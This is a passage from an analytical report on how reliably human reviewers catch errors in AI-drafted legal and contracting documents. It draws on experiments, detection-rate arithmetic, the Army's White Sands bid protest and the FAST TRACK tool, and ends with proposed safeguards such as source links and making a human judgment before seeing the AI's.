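Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant to help with the checking. For each requirement, software retrieves the most relevant pages of the file, and a language model, GPT-4.1, picks out quotations and tables related to the requirement. Ordinary software looks for each quotation in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining quotations. This design should keep out invented quotations, but the model can still cite a real sentence that doesn't support its recommendation.

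To test the assistant, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and divided them at random into two groups. Each student was given 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. Both groups had the files and a list of seven requirements, but only one group saw the assistant's recommendations.

On average, the students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6%, and spent 26% less time on each requirement. The largest statistically significant reduction in errors was 62%, on the requirement about whether the evidence supported the balance of the debt. The largest statistically significant reduction in time was 34%, on the requirement about the date of the last payment and whether the claim had expired.

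The 62% says less about catching defects than it seems to. The published rates for the balance requirement imply roughly these counts:

| Balance requirement, 204 reviews in each group | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 14 | 14 |
| Defects missed | 3 | 2 |
| False alarms | 26 | 9 |
| Total errors | 29 | 11 |

Of the 18 errors the assistant prevented, 17 were false alarms, where a student reported a defect in a file that had none. Each false alarm could delay a valid case. But in a contracting office, a false alarm usually takes only a few minutes to check against the regulations, while a missed defect can end up in the contract.

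Across all seven requirements, the unaided students found about 67 of 89 defects (75%) and the aided students about 75 (84%). Six of the eight additional finds came from checking whether the amounts in the request matched those in the original complaint. On the debtor's address, the aided students found one defect fewer than the unaided students. Worledge and colleagues warn that such small numbers of defects limit what anyone can conclude.

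### When the assistant was wrong

The defects in that calculation were in the court files, but the trial also produced evidence of how well people catch an AI system's own mistakes, because the assistant sometimes gave the wrong recommendation. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of these mistakes. They also found cases under several requirements where aided students accepted a wrong recommendation but unaided students got the answer right. They plot the counts for each requirement but give no overall detection rate.

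The average scores allow a rough check on how often students overruled correct recommendations. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, unaided students about 88%, and students with the assistant about 94%. The assistant would therefore get about 73 of every 1,000 requirements wrong. If students caught more than half of those mistakes, no more than 36 would remain. But students with the assistant made about 63 errors per 1,000, so at least 25 or so must have come from overruling correct recommendations.

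Human review improved the assistant's answers by about one percentage point, and Worledge and colleagues do not claim that this difference is statistically significant. On one requirement, students with the assistant did slightly worse than the assistant alone. The assistant improved the students' work far more than their review improved its answers, so the result is good evidence for using the assistant but only weak evidence for relying on people to check it.

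Court staff might do better or worse than the students, who were new to the work but had more than twice the usual time and an explicit list of requirements, which the court's standard procedure does not provide. Each student took part in a single four-hour session, too short for anyone to grow careless from long use. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which could show whether people rely on the assistant more as they get used to it.

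According to Worledge and colleagues, earlier trials of legal AI mainly measured speed and quality. In a 2024 trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 59 law students worked much faster with GPT-4, with little or no change in the quality of their drafting. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to read. AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This result may be relevant to an evaluation board choosing between highlighted proposals and summaries, although complaints differ from bids.

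### Looking for evidence after seeing the answer

A reviewer who reads an AI answer before checking it may look for evidence that supports it. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this tendency. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In both experiments the AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

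For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 192 participants online. Each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and then gave final answers. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% if they had simply accepted the chatbot's original answers.

For each participant, one of the four original answers was wrong. In 72 of those 192 cases, the participant ended up with the right answer, a detection rate of 38%. Tossing a coin would have given about 50%. The 38% also overstates how often participants caught the error themselves, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues judged that participants had exposed contradictions or pieced together useful information in 40 cases, or 21% of the 192.

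The participants also rejected some correct advice. Their overall score implies that they got only about 82% of the questions right when the chatbot's original answer was correct. Half of them had read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This half did better when the chatbot was wrong, but was not significantly more accurate overall.

The second experiment was closer to office work. In it, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. The pay was about $840 in total, and some could earn another $15 for every correct answer.

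The group with the guidance scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%, no better than the AI's own 75%. A separate group of ten people who saw no AI answer also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, but ten people are too few to show that avoiding AI produces better researchers.

After doing their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants who found support for any part of an explanation may have become more confident in its conclusion.

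This could easily happen with a contract. Suppose a draft says that the contracting officer's representative may approve price increases, and cites clause 252.201-7000. A specialist looks up the clause, sees that it exists and concerns these representatives, and stops before reading that they cannot make changes that affect the price.

Contracting staff know far more about contracts than these freelancers did, and current models are better than GPT-4. The wider evidence is also mixed. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did worse on decision tasks but better on tasks that involved creating content. It also tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task. The average loss disappeared when the reviewers looked only at studies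 from 2022 and 2023.

### Editing a machine's draft

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six doctors wrote discharge notes, the records a hospital makes when a patient leaves, both by hand and by editing a language model's draft. The editing is closer to what a contract specialist does with an AI draft. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors (83%) removed it and the least experienced left it in, but this detection rate is based on a single error.

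The audit also found six omissions. When the doctors wrote notes for the same patients by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes, so many of the items may have been unimportant. The comparison does not show how often the doctors who edited the drafts put the items back.

*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports an even better result, in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a doctor who corrects a note has usually just seen the patient and can check the note against memory, while a selection authority who reads an AI-assisted summary of a 200-page bid may never have read the bid. Medical notes are also much shorter. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of four and a half minutes to edit one, while reading a long requirements package once could take two working days.

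Lawyers have described errors that an edit of this kind would not reveal. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), which reports interviews with public defenders, one lawyer said AI research tools often cite real cases for principles the cases do not contain. In the lawyer's example, an answer on whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence sounded reasonable but cited a case that did not support it. Others said misleading summaries and interpretations were harder to detect than plain citation errors. These are opinions from interviews, so they do not give a detection rate.

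Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 court filings that contained invented citations, which should be easier to catch because one search can show that a case does not exist. The number of such filings has grown each year, and some came from people without lawyers. The count leaves out invented citations caught before filing, so it can't give a detection rate either, but it shows that people often skip even the simplest check.

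A written policy requiring review does not guarantee that the review happens. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations even though the law firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. Williams attributes this to the policy's failure to specify how much checking that tool and task required. A simpler explanation is that the lawyer ignored the policy, in which case more detail might not have helped.

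### Why reading can't reliably reveal omissions

A reviewer can look up a false statement, but with an omission, Williams writes, "Nothing in the output points to what is absent". He concludes that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do, and that reviewing the output cannot be enough "even in principle".

When a document's contents are predictable, a reviewer with a checklist can see what is missing, such as a required contract clause, without writing the document again. The law students in the default-judgment trial did much the same. California law lists what a debt buyer must prove, so they could search a file for each item and report missing evidence.

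For other documents there is no list to use. The facts an evaluation board will need from a bid can't be known in advance, because they depend on what the bidder wrote. If a summary leaves out an offer, such as mechanics who can work nights at no extra cost, a reviewer who checks each sentence of the summary against the bid will not find the omission, because those sentences lead only to the pages the model used.

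*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* describes a prototype in which a language model lists the key facts from a witness's testimony, with page and line numbers. Software then marks each fact as present, partly present or missing in the summary, which gives the reader a definite set of gaps to consider. But the model may also leave facts out of the list, and if the summary omits the same facts, the software will not mark them as missing.

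Omissions also distort measurements of human review. The corrections that an office's staff make to AI drafts include only the errors someone noticed, so a long list of them does not prove that the check works. To calculate a detection rate, the office also needs to know the total number of errors, which for omissions means having someone independently establish what each document should have contained.

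### When the AI checks the human's draft

The Air Force's 39th Contracting Squadron has been testing a tool called Augmented Contract Review at Incirlik Air Base in Türkiye. A contracting officer writes the document and the AI reviews it, which reverses the usual roles. The software compares the draft with the acquisition regulations, local policy and past contract files, then lists possible faults, such as a missing clause or an incomplete justification. For each finding, it cites a rule and explains the risk, and the officer decides whether to act on it.

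An AI tool that writes a solicitation can introduce mistakes, which go out to bidders if the officer overlooks them. When the officer writes the solicitation and the tool checks it, a mistake the tool overlooks leaves the document no worse than it would have been without the tool, as long as the officer was equally careful. Automation bias could make the officer less careful, because an officer who expects the software to find missing clauses may stop looking for them.

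A trial in which software checks people's work can show how well the software finds their errors, but it should not count as evidence of how well people find errors in AI drafts.

It is also weak evidence for the tool. Haroun is the chief executive of Eudia, which makes the software, and his two co-authors work there too, one of them a former contracting officer. By April 2026 they had about five months of data from an Air Force research contract. They drew their results from system logs, user comments and the company's own estimates. They had no comparison group and do not give the number of documents or users.

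Haroun reports early signs of lower error rates in market research reports, sole-source justifications and award documents, but does not give the rates. He says the logs show that the software consistently detects missing clauses and other faults. However, the logs can't include faults the software missed, and they don't show whether a reported fault was real unless someone checked.

The claims about speed are projections. Haroun estimates that the tool could shorten small purchases by 31% and competitive source selections by 43%. The published paper still has both percentages in square brackets, possibly because the authors meant to return to them. It gives the reduction for the average purchase across contracting squadrons as 31% in one place and 34% in another.

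In Haroun's interviews, acquisition staff from several Air Force and Space Force organisations worried that officers who only review AI-written documents would get used to accepting them and gradually lose their expertise. Eudia has a commercial interest in this argument, because its product starts with a human draft. The worry is still reasonable, given how the radiologists behaved after ten correct suggestions.

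### Can a human check make a bad system look acceptable?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring a human check can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. His examples include algorithms that help decide whether to release a defendant before trial or investigate a family for child neglect.

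He argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes officials and the public more willing to accept a faulty system, because they expect a person to correct its mistakes. When the person fails to do so, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, usually a fairly junior employee, rather than answer for choosing the system.

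The second step applies to contracting too. Suppose an Army office buys a drafting tool and gives each specialist an hour to check a 300-page package, and one specialist misses a wrong quantity. Under the Army's guidance, the specialist is responsible for the product, although somebody else chose the tool and set the deadline. A manager can point to the specialist's approval without having to explain why an hour seemed like enough time.

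Green would require the agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could not use the system without approval.

People also make mistakes without AI. The Los Angeles court granted six seriously defective requests, the doctors left items out of their handwritten notes, and Gill's software at the tax agency has led to the correction of more than 200,000 clause errors in contract documents. If contracting officers already miss clauses, a tool that misses fewer could be an improvement even if nobody checks its work very well. In the default-judgment trial, students with the assistant were more accurate than students without it.

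Green does not deny this. He cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately than public servants, and he does not want governments to ban algorithms or abandon human oversight. The reply answers anyone who would reject AI because reviewers are fallible, but it doesn't address his complaint about agencies that offer the reviewer as the safeguard without testing whether the reviewer catches errors. The Army could defend a drafting tool by showing that the finished contracts contain fewer errors than before, but a reviewer's signature on each contract would not show that.

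His first step is weaker for contract documents. Most of the systems he discusses make predictions about people, and an official can't look up whether a prediction will come true. A draft contract often has sources that a reviewer can open, which should make errors of commission easier to catch than a bad prediction, at least for a reviewer with enough time. Having the sources helps much less with omissions.

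### How many errors remain

The number of errors left after review depends on both the tool and the reviewer:

errors remaining = number of checks × share the tool gets wrong × (1 − detection rate)

The figures in this example are invented. A contract requires 200 separate checks, such as whether a clause belongs in it or a quantity is right. The tool gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 10 errors. The reviewer catches 60% of the errors, or 6, and 4 remain.

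The office then gets a better tool that is wrong only 1% of the time, so each contract has an average of 2 errors. If the reviewer still caught 60% of them, an average of 0.8 would remain. But the reviewer now sees so few mistakes that checking seems pointless, and the detection rate falls to 20%. An average of 1.6 errors remain, twice as many as at the 60% rate.

| Tool's error rate | Detection rate | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
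|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 1% | 60% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 20% | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 3% | 20% | 6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

The better tool is still worth having because it leaves 1.6 errors instead of 4, and it would leave only 2 even if the reviewer caught nothing. But a smaller improvement in the tool could leave more errors than before. If the new tool were wrong 3% of the time and detection fell to 20%, 4.8 errors would remain. At that detection rate, the new tool's error rate has to be below 2.5% to leave fewer errors than the old tool.

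It is uncertain whether detection would fall this far. The mammogram experiment gives reason to expect some drop, since the radiologists trusted the suggestions after seeing ten correct ones, but the experiment tested only one error rate. An office can't assume that the detection rate it measured with one tool will hold for the next.

Detection rates can also differ by kind of error, which a single overall rate doesn't show. If 6 of the original 10 errors are visible and 4 are omissions, a reviewer who catches 80% of the visible errors and 30% of the omissions still catches 60% overall. Four errors remain, but on average 2.8 of them are omissions. The reviewed contract would look more accurate than it is, because most of the remaining errors are things left out of the text.

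The formula also leaves out new errors that reviewers introduce, and both the law students and the online participants changed some correct answers to wrong ones. With the better tool, 198 of the 200 checks are correct before review. If the reviewer wrongly changes 1% of those, that adds about 2 errors, while a 20% detection rate removes only 0.4. Review would then raise the number of errors in the contract from 2 to about 3.6.

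## What happened in the Army's White Sands award?

Bid protests provide a different kind of evidence about human review than experiments do, because the agency has to hand over documents behind its decision and the losing company's lawyers search them for mistakes. The dispute over a contract at White Sands Missile Range is the fullest public example involving AI because it revealed both AI-written evaluations of real bids and the Army's official evaluations of the same bids.

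### The competition

White Sands, in New Mexico, is the largest open-air land test range in the Department of Defense. On 23 May 2025 the Army invited bids for engineering support at its test centre, according to GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), the decision on the first protest. The Army would pay the winner's costs plus a fixed fee, and the contract would last five and a half years if the Army used every option.

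Three companies bid. Southwest Range Services, a joint venture, held the existing contract. TRAX International, based in Las Vegas, did similar work for the Army at Yuma Proving Ground.

The Army judged the bids on four factors. Mission capability counted most, then past performance, then small business participation. Price counted for significantly less than those three combined. Mission capability had two parts. Management and staffing counted for significantly more than continuity of operations, which covered taking over the work without interruption.

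| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding (1 significant strength, 2 strengths) | Outstanding (2 significant strengths, 4 strengths) |
| Continuity of operations | Good (2 strengths, 1 weakness) | Outstanding (3 significant strengths) |
| Mission capability overall | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
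| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Evaluated price | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

TRAX was about $29.4 million cheaper than Southwest Range. The selection authority saw no meaningful difference between the two companies on past performance or small business participation, but he decided that Southwest Range's technical superiority was worth the extra money. Both companies had the same overall rating for mission capability, so his choice depended on the individual strengths behind the ratings, and those strengths came from the evaluation board.

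### The weakness the Army conceded

The board assigned TRAX one weakness, for planning to mirror White Sands' own organisational structure when it took on the existing contractor's staff. TRAX objected that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and that the section on taking over staff described no such plan. The Army conceded that it had "errantly assigned" the weakness, but called this a "harmless error".

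This error of commission was easy to check, since anyone could have opened the right section of the proposal and looked for the plan. The selection authority nevertheless repeated the weakness in his decision document.

TRAX later alleged in its court complaint, quoted by Federal News Network, that the weakness "appears to be a classic AI hallucination", with invented references to the proposal that nobody on the board had checked. TRAX did not establish this. A language model can attribute a plan to a company that never proposed it, but so can a human evaluator who remembers a phrase from one section and connects it with another. TRAX had said that mirroring appeared once elsewhere in its proposal, which fits a misplaced reference at least as well as an invented one.

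### The prejudice test

A protester must show both that the agency made a mistake and that the mistake caused competitive prejudice. GAO finds prejudice if the company would have had a "substantial chance" of winning had the agency acted properly. The company doesn't have to prove that it would have won, but GAO will not uphold a protest when there is no reasonable possibility that the error mattered.

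The selection authority listed the weakness when he set out the findings on each bid, but his explanation for preferring Southwest Range never mentioned it and concentrated on that company's strengths. The weakness also belonged to the less important part of mission capability. GAO therefore concluded that he had not relied on it and denied the protest on 14 May 2026. This left Southwest Range free to perform the contract, as Bloomberg Tax's *Southwest Range Keeps $449 Million Army Missile Testing Award* (2026) reported when GAO released the decision six days later.

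The numbers of strengths support GAO's conclusion. Even without the weakness, TRAX would have had one significant strength and four ordinary ones across the two parts of mission capability, while Southwest Range had five significant strengths and four ordinary ones.

TRAX argued in its complaint that removing the weakness could have changed the result because the bids were $29.4 million apart. The argument has some merit, since a weakness can influence a decision without appearing in the explanation, for instance by lowering a rating. TRAX was rated Good for continuity of operations and Southwest Range was rated Outstanding, and a corrected evaluation might have narrowed that gap. But GAO had the selection authority's written reasons, which suggested that removing the weakness would not have changed the result.

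Without a test like this, a slip anywhere in a long evaluation report could reopen a competition and delay the work. The drawback is that a company can lose a protest over an evaluation that was defective. *Judge Rejects Protest Over $152M Military Scrap Sale* (Setty, 2026) reports that the US Court of Federal Claims found the Defense Logistics Agency's evaluation of offers irrational, but the protester still lost because it had not shown prejudice.

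### How GAO compared the evaluation with the bids

GAO does not score the bids again, but it does compare disputed findings with them, and two of TRAX's other arguments show how.

The board had credited Southwest Range with a plan to keep 100% of the existing workforce. TRAX said this was wrong because Southwest Range's proposal gave a figure of 97%. GAO checked the passage and found that the 97% described the start of the existing contract, in December 2019. For the new contract, Southwest Range had proposed to keep everyone. The board had read the proposal correctly, and TRAX had taken the number out of context. People worry about AI summaries making this sort of mistake, but here a company with specialist lawyers and a large contract at stake made it.

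In its other argument, TRAX said the evaluation had omitted a strength that TRAX deserved. Southwest Range had received a significant strength for its streamlined management, and TRAX said its own management was leaner. A bidder who claims this kind of unequal treatment must show that the two proposals were nearly identical on the point. GAO compared the organisation charts and rejected the argument, because Southwest Range's main departments all reported directly to the programme manager, while several of TRAX's reported to a deputy first.

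That requirement makes some omissions hard to challenge. If a board relies on a summary that leaves out an offer only one bidder made, such as free night shifts, the winner's evaluation will contain no matching strength for that bidder to point to. The bidder would have to argue that ignoring the offer was unreasonable in itself, and evaluators have wide discretion over what deserves a strength.

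### FAST TRACK and the changing account of who saw its reports

TRAX took its hallucination claim to the Court of Federal Claims in a complaint filed in late July 2026 (No. 26-796), according to Defense One. TRAX said the documents given to GAO did not show whether a board member or a tool had identified Southwest Range's strengths. The Army had said that the selection authority did not use AI, but TRAX told the court that the Army "refused to say" whether the board had.

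A protester can usually learn more at the U.S. Court of Federal Claims than at GAO. Crowell & Moring's *COFC* (2022) describes the record available at GAO as limited and the court's as much fuller, and says the court had become more willing to examine whether the government's record was complete. In *Noblis Msd, LLC v. United States*, the judge describes the court's process as a "trial on the record", so a document missing from the administrative record can change the judge's findings of fact.

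In the TRAX case, the missing documents came from FAST TRACK, the Army's proposal-evaluation tool. National Law Review gives a detailed account of the court's opinion, which the court publicly reissued on 22 September 2026. The Army had assigned an analyst to test whether FAST TRACK could help in future source selections. The analyst used it to evaluate all three White Sands proposals, and officials working on the award received reports on the bids they were judging. Testing the tool on proposals from a finished competition would have kept its output away from a live decision.

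The government's account of what happened to those reports did not hold up.

| Question | The government's position | What the court learned or found |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the reports? | At first, that the evaluation board had viewed only one | The reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had also gone to three people, including the contracting officer and two board members |
| When did the analyst generate them? | After the board had finished its evaluations | Probably earlier, because one report overlapped with the board's final evaluation |
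| Did the board use them? | No, the output was "not useable" | Several passages in one official evaluation were nearly identical to the AI's |

The government corrected its account of who had received the reports in supplementary declarations, which are formal written statements of fact. The error could have been innocent. An official might have forgotten an attachment they never opened, or a lawyer might have asked the board's chair but not the analyst. Still, the government needed more than one attempt to establish who had received AI evaluations in a $449 million purchase, which suggests that nobody had kept a reliable list.

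### Considering a report and relying on it

The government argued that the reports did not belong in the administrative record because they had never entered the contract file or played a part in the decision. The court disagreed, distinguishing between considering a document and relying on it.

Suppose a board member evaluating the invented repair-shop contract reads an AI report that lists 14 mechanics as a weakness. She rereads the proposal, decides that 14 is enough and records no weakness. She has considered the report but not relied on it. Under the court's reasoning, the report should still go into the record if it is relevant to the protest.

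According to National Law Review, the court gave three reasons for including the White Sands reports:

- They were relevant, because the analyst had generated them to assess these particular proposals and not as a general demonstration of the software.
- They probably dated from before the board finished its work, despite the government's claim that they came afterwards.
- Officials had considered them. The whole board had met to view the report on the third bidder, and whether members found it reliable "has no bearing on whether it was considered".

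The court accepted that the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had been considered because they were distributed to the contracting officer and two board members. This is a generous test, since people do not read everything they receive. But a stricter test would be hard to apply. The agency would decide what the court could see by describing what its officials had found useful, and neither the judge nor the bidder would have the documents needed to question that description.

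National Law Review notes that the ruling does not entitle bidders to every document connected with AI or require agencies to preserve every AI-generated analysis. The ruling also helps only when a report survives, and there may be no report to add to the record if the tool saves nothing. US Special Operations Command has told bidders that its own tool saves nothing.

### Near-identical sentences about the third bidder

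Once the reports were in the record, the court compared them with the official evaluations. Several passages in the third bidder's evaluation matched the AI's report almost sentence for sentence. The whole board had viewed that report, which the government had described as unusable. The evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range had minimal overlap with the AI's reports.

Documents can match because their writers copied from the same source, such as the solicitation. That would explain a shared phrase more easily than several shared sentences in a row. The court thought the AI's output may have informed the board's work.

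TRAX still lost. It had asked the court to give the Army's findings less deference because AI might have shaped them. Courts normally accept evaluators' judgments if they are reasonable, but TRAX argued in its complaint that this deference belongs to "agency judgments and discretion, not algorithms". That argument is persuasive if officials sign a finding without thinking about it. It is much weaker if an official reads an AI-drafted finding, compares it with the bid and agrees, because the official has then made a judgment, just as they would after reading a colleague's draft.

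The court held that "more is needed" than AI use alone to justify closer scrutiny of the findings, as quoted in a second article in National Law Review. TRAX had not identified any inaccuracy in the challenged findings that it could trace to the AI, or explained why relying on AI would undermine accurate findings. Similar conclusions did not prove improper influence either, which seems right, because two competent readers of the same bid should often agree.

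The matching passages were also about the third bidder. Even if the board had copied its whole evaluation of that company, correcting the evaluation would not obviously have moved TRAX ahead of Southwest Range. The third bidder had more reason to object, but GAO's decision lists only TRAX as the protester, with Southwest Range joining to defend its award.

Before the ruling, Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told Federal News Network that agencies would now have to prove that a person "meaningfully reviewed" what AI produced. The court instead put the burden of proof on TRAX. Southwest Range kept the award, and no one proved where the mirroring weakness came from.

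### The order to four government attorneys

The government's statements about FAST TRACK led to a separate inquiry. On 5 October 2026, the court issued an order seeking more information about the government's declarations, according to National Law Review. Three days later, *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that a judge of the court had ordered four government attorneys to explain why they should not face sanctions for factual misrepresentations about the Army's use of AI to evaluate proposals. The two reports probably describe the same order.

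Such an order gives attorneys a chance to answer before the judge decides whether to punish them. It does not establish that any of the four meant to mislead the court. Attorneys rely on agency officials to tell them what happened, so the false statements may have started with Army staff. The duty of candour covers statements of fact as well as law, so the supplementary declarations might count in the attorneys' favour as corrections, depending on what prompted them.

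Like a contracting officer with a machine-written draft, the attorneys had a plausible account from someone else and had to decide how much to check before signing it. Checking would have meant asking the analyst who had received each report and searching the relevant emails.

The Army had done that kind of checking on another issue in the same dispute. TRAX claimed that Southwest Range had a conflict of interest because it might have to test products made by its owners' affiliates. GAO says a contracting officer obtained declarations from two company officers denying this. She also collected a list of products that the affiliates had delivered to the Department of Defense since April 2024, and staff at the range checked whether Southwest Range had tested any of them. GAO found no clear evidence that the investigation was unreasonable, largely because the Army had not relied only on the companies'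 statements.

### An abandoned AI claim and an evaluation without reasons

According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026), Salient CRGT had earlier alleged that part of the Department of Defense improperly used AI instead of employees to evaluate bids. GAO treated that allegation as abandoned. The docket page for GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc. (HS002125QE008)* (2026) identifies the agency as the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency and lists the protest as denied.

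GAO generally treats a claim as abandoned when an agency answers it and the protester does not respond. The dismissal therefore does not show whether the agency used AI or how well anyone checked the output. TRAX got further because it obtained the reports in court and could compare them with the evaluations.

A company can also win in court without mentioning AI. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) describes *Eleit Technology, Inc. v. United States*, which the Court of Federal Claims decided on 9 January 2026. Eleit had lost an order from the Army's Aviation and Missile Command to LogiCore. Army evaluators rated both companies "Acceptable". Their worksheets mostly repeated the definition of that rating and did not explain what in either proposal had earned it.

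The Army had promised to choose the offer with the greatest overall benefit, giving technical quality more weight than price. All five worksheets recorded only that the proposals adequately covered each part of the work "at a minimum", so the selection authority had no documented differences in quality to weigh. The Army also required any experience a company cited to be less than five years old. LogiCore cited much older experience, and the evaluators did not record how they dealt with it.

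The court blocked the order. The Army still had to explain its ratings even though it used a streamlined purchasing procedure. In *Judge Sustains Protest Over $10.9M Army Logistics Contract*, Setty (2026) reports what appears to be the same ruling and says the court found a "substantial chance" that the protester would have won under a proper evaluation. Eleit therefore seems to have passed the prejudice test that TRAX failed at GAO.

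Eleit won because the Army had not written down its reasons, while TRAX lost, despite a conceded error and a set of AI reports, because it could not undermine the reasons the Army had recorded. This difference could matter more as AI use spreads, because language models are good at writing reasons. If Eleit's evaluators had asked a model to justify each "Acceptable" rating, it could have filled the worksheets with specific paragraphs about each proposal, giving the court an explanation to review even if the evaluators had read no more of the bids.

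Those paragraphs could fail in a protest if they contained false statements that the losing company could find, or gave reasons that did not support the rating. But evaluators used to have to do at least some of the thinking themselves to write a required explanation. With a language model, they can formally meet the requirement with much less thought.

### What a protest can reveal about a reviewer's work

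A losing bidder knows its own proposal very well, so it is good at spotting false statements about it. TRAX found the mirroring weakness after the Army's reviewers had let it through. GAO's protective order, which controlled access to confidential material, also allowed TRAX's lawyers to examine parts of its rival's proposal, which bidders do not normally see. Litigation can also establish when a tool generated a report and who received it. National Law Review suggests companies ask about both in the debriefing, before they decide whether to protest.

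It is much harder to learn how carefully someone checked the output. A board member who confirms that an AI-written sentence matches the proposal and then pastes it into the report produces the same text as one who pastes it without opening the proposal. A reviewer who rewrites the sentence leaves less overlap but may not have checked it any more carefully. The near-identical passages about the third bidder are therefore good evidence that AI text influenced the evaluation, but they do little to show whether anyone verified it.

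Protests can't be used to calculate what share of errors reviewers catch, either. Companies challenge only some awards, and their lawyers look for errors that hurt their client or helped the winner, so they have no reason to point out an undeserved strength in their client's evaluation. In the White Sands case, the Army conceded one false weakness, but nobody counted all the errors in the board's drafts or recorded how many its members corrected before they finished.

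The prejudice test depends on how an error affected the competition, not on how good the review was. A board can lose a protest over one decisive mistake even if it checked 500 findings, and it can win without checking any if its mistakes were small or the winner was far enough ahead.

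## What would make the human check more reliable?

A bid protest exposes errors only after the award, so improvements to the human check have to come earlier. Six measures look promising: links to sources, a human judgment made before the AI's, a separate search for omissions, planted errors, random second reviews, and saved prompts and outputs. Nobody appears to have published a trial of any of them with contracting officers or judge advocates. All six also need reviewers with the time and knowledge to carry them out.

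### Links from each statement to its source

In a linked summary, a reviewer who points at a statement such as "The company offers 14 mechanics" sees the passage of the bid it is based on. This makes it quicker to check for statements that the bid doesn't support.

The best evidence comes from medicine. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) gave 20 people, many from a hospital's patient advisory council, medical notes with summaries by GPT-4. Some summaries contained real hallucinations. Readers who had links from the summary to the notes answered 70% of the questions about those hallucinations correctly, compared with 12.5% for readers without links (which works out to 28 and 5 answers out of 40). The links also cut the average time from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. Although readers without links got most of these questions wrong, they were not significantly less confident than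 readers with links.

A contracting office would probably see a smaller gain. The questions steered readers towards the faulty part of the summary, and nobody does that for an evaluation board. The notes were also only about 300 words long, whereas in a 200-page bid, a condition that changes the meaning of the linked passage may be 100 pages away.

The links can be wrong too. Doctors found 129 of 159 links completely correct and 12 incorrect, and the other 18 had smaller problems. A correct link may also lead to a real source that doesn't support the statement, and *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that checking only whether a cited case exists will miss this.

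Many people never open the source. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users checked references more than users of the other chatbots tested, but still clicked on only about 12% of them. Putting the source passage in the same window seems to help. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers judged an AI's fact-checks, with two source passages available beside each one. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, 64% opened both passages every time. However, checking two short passages is much less work than checking a bid.

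Proper validation is slow. In a study by Kambhamettu and colleagues, medical experts typically took 10 to 25 minutes to check and correct one 150-word summary and its links. At that pace, a 4,000-word summary of a bid would take about 4.5 to 11 hours.

### A human judgment before the AI's

Evaluators can read the bid and record their findings before opening the AI's report, and software could keep the report locked until they do. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and it is meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Evaluators can then compare the AI's list with their own and see a weakness the AI reported wrongly or a strength it missed.

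One reason to have reviewers make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which the AI's answer anchors only people who see it before judging for themselves. This is an assumption of the model, not a trial result.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 800 people in which making AI advice available cut the share of responses that withheld judgment by about 30 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 17 points, or 11 when the stakes were higher. This is good evidence that AI advice can make people's judgment worse, but the experiment did not test whether delaying the advice would prevent this.

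Related remedies have had discouraging results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes a study of three interventions meant to reduce overreliance on AI. Each made people accept less bad advice in at least some conditions, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. Similarly, a board that became suspicious of every AI finding would be no better at telling which findings were wrong.

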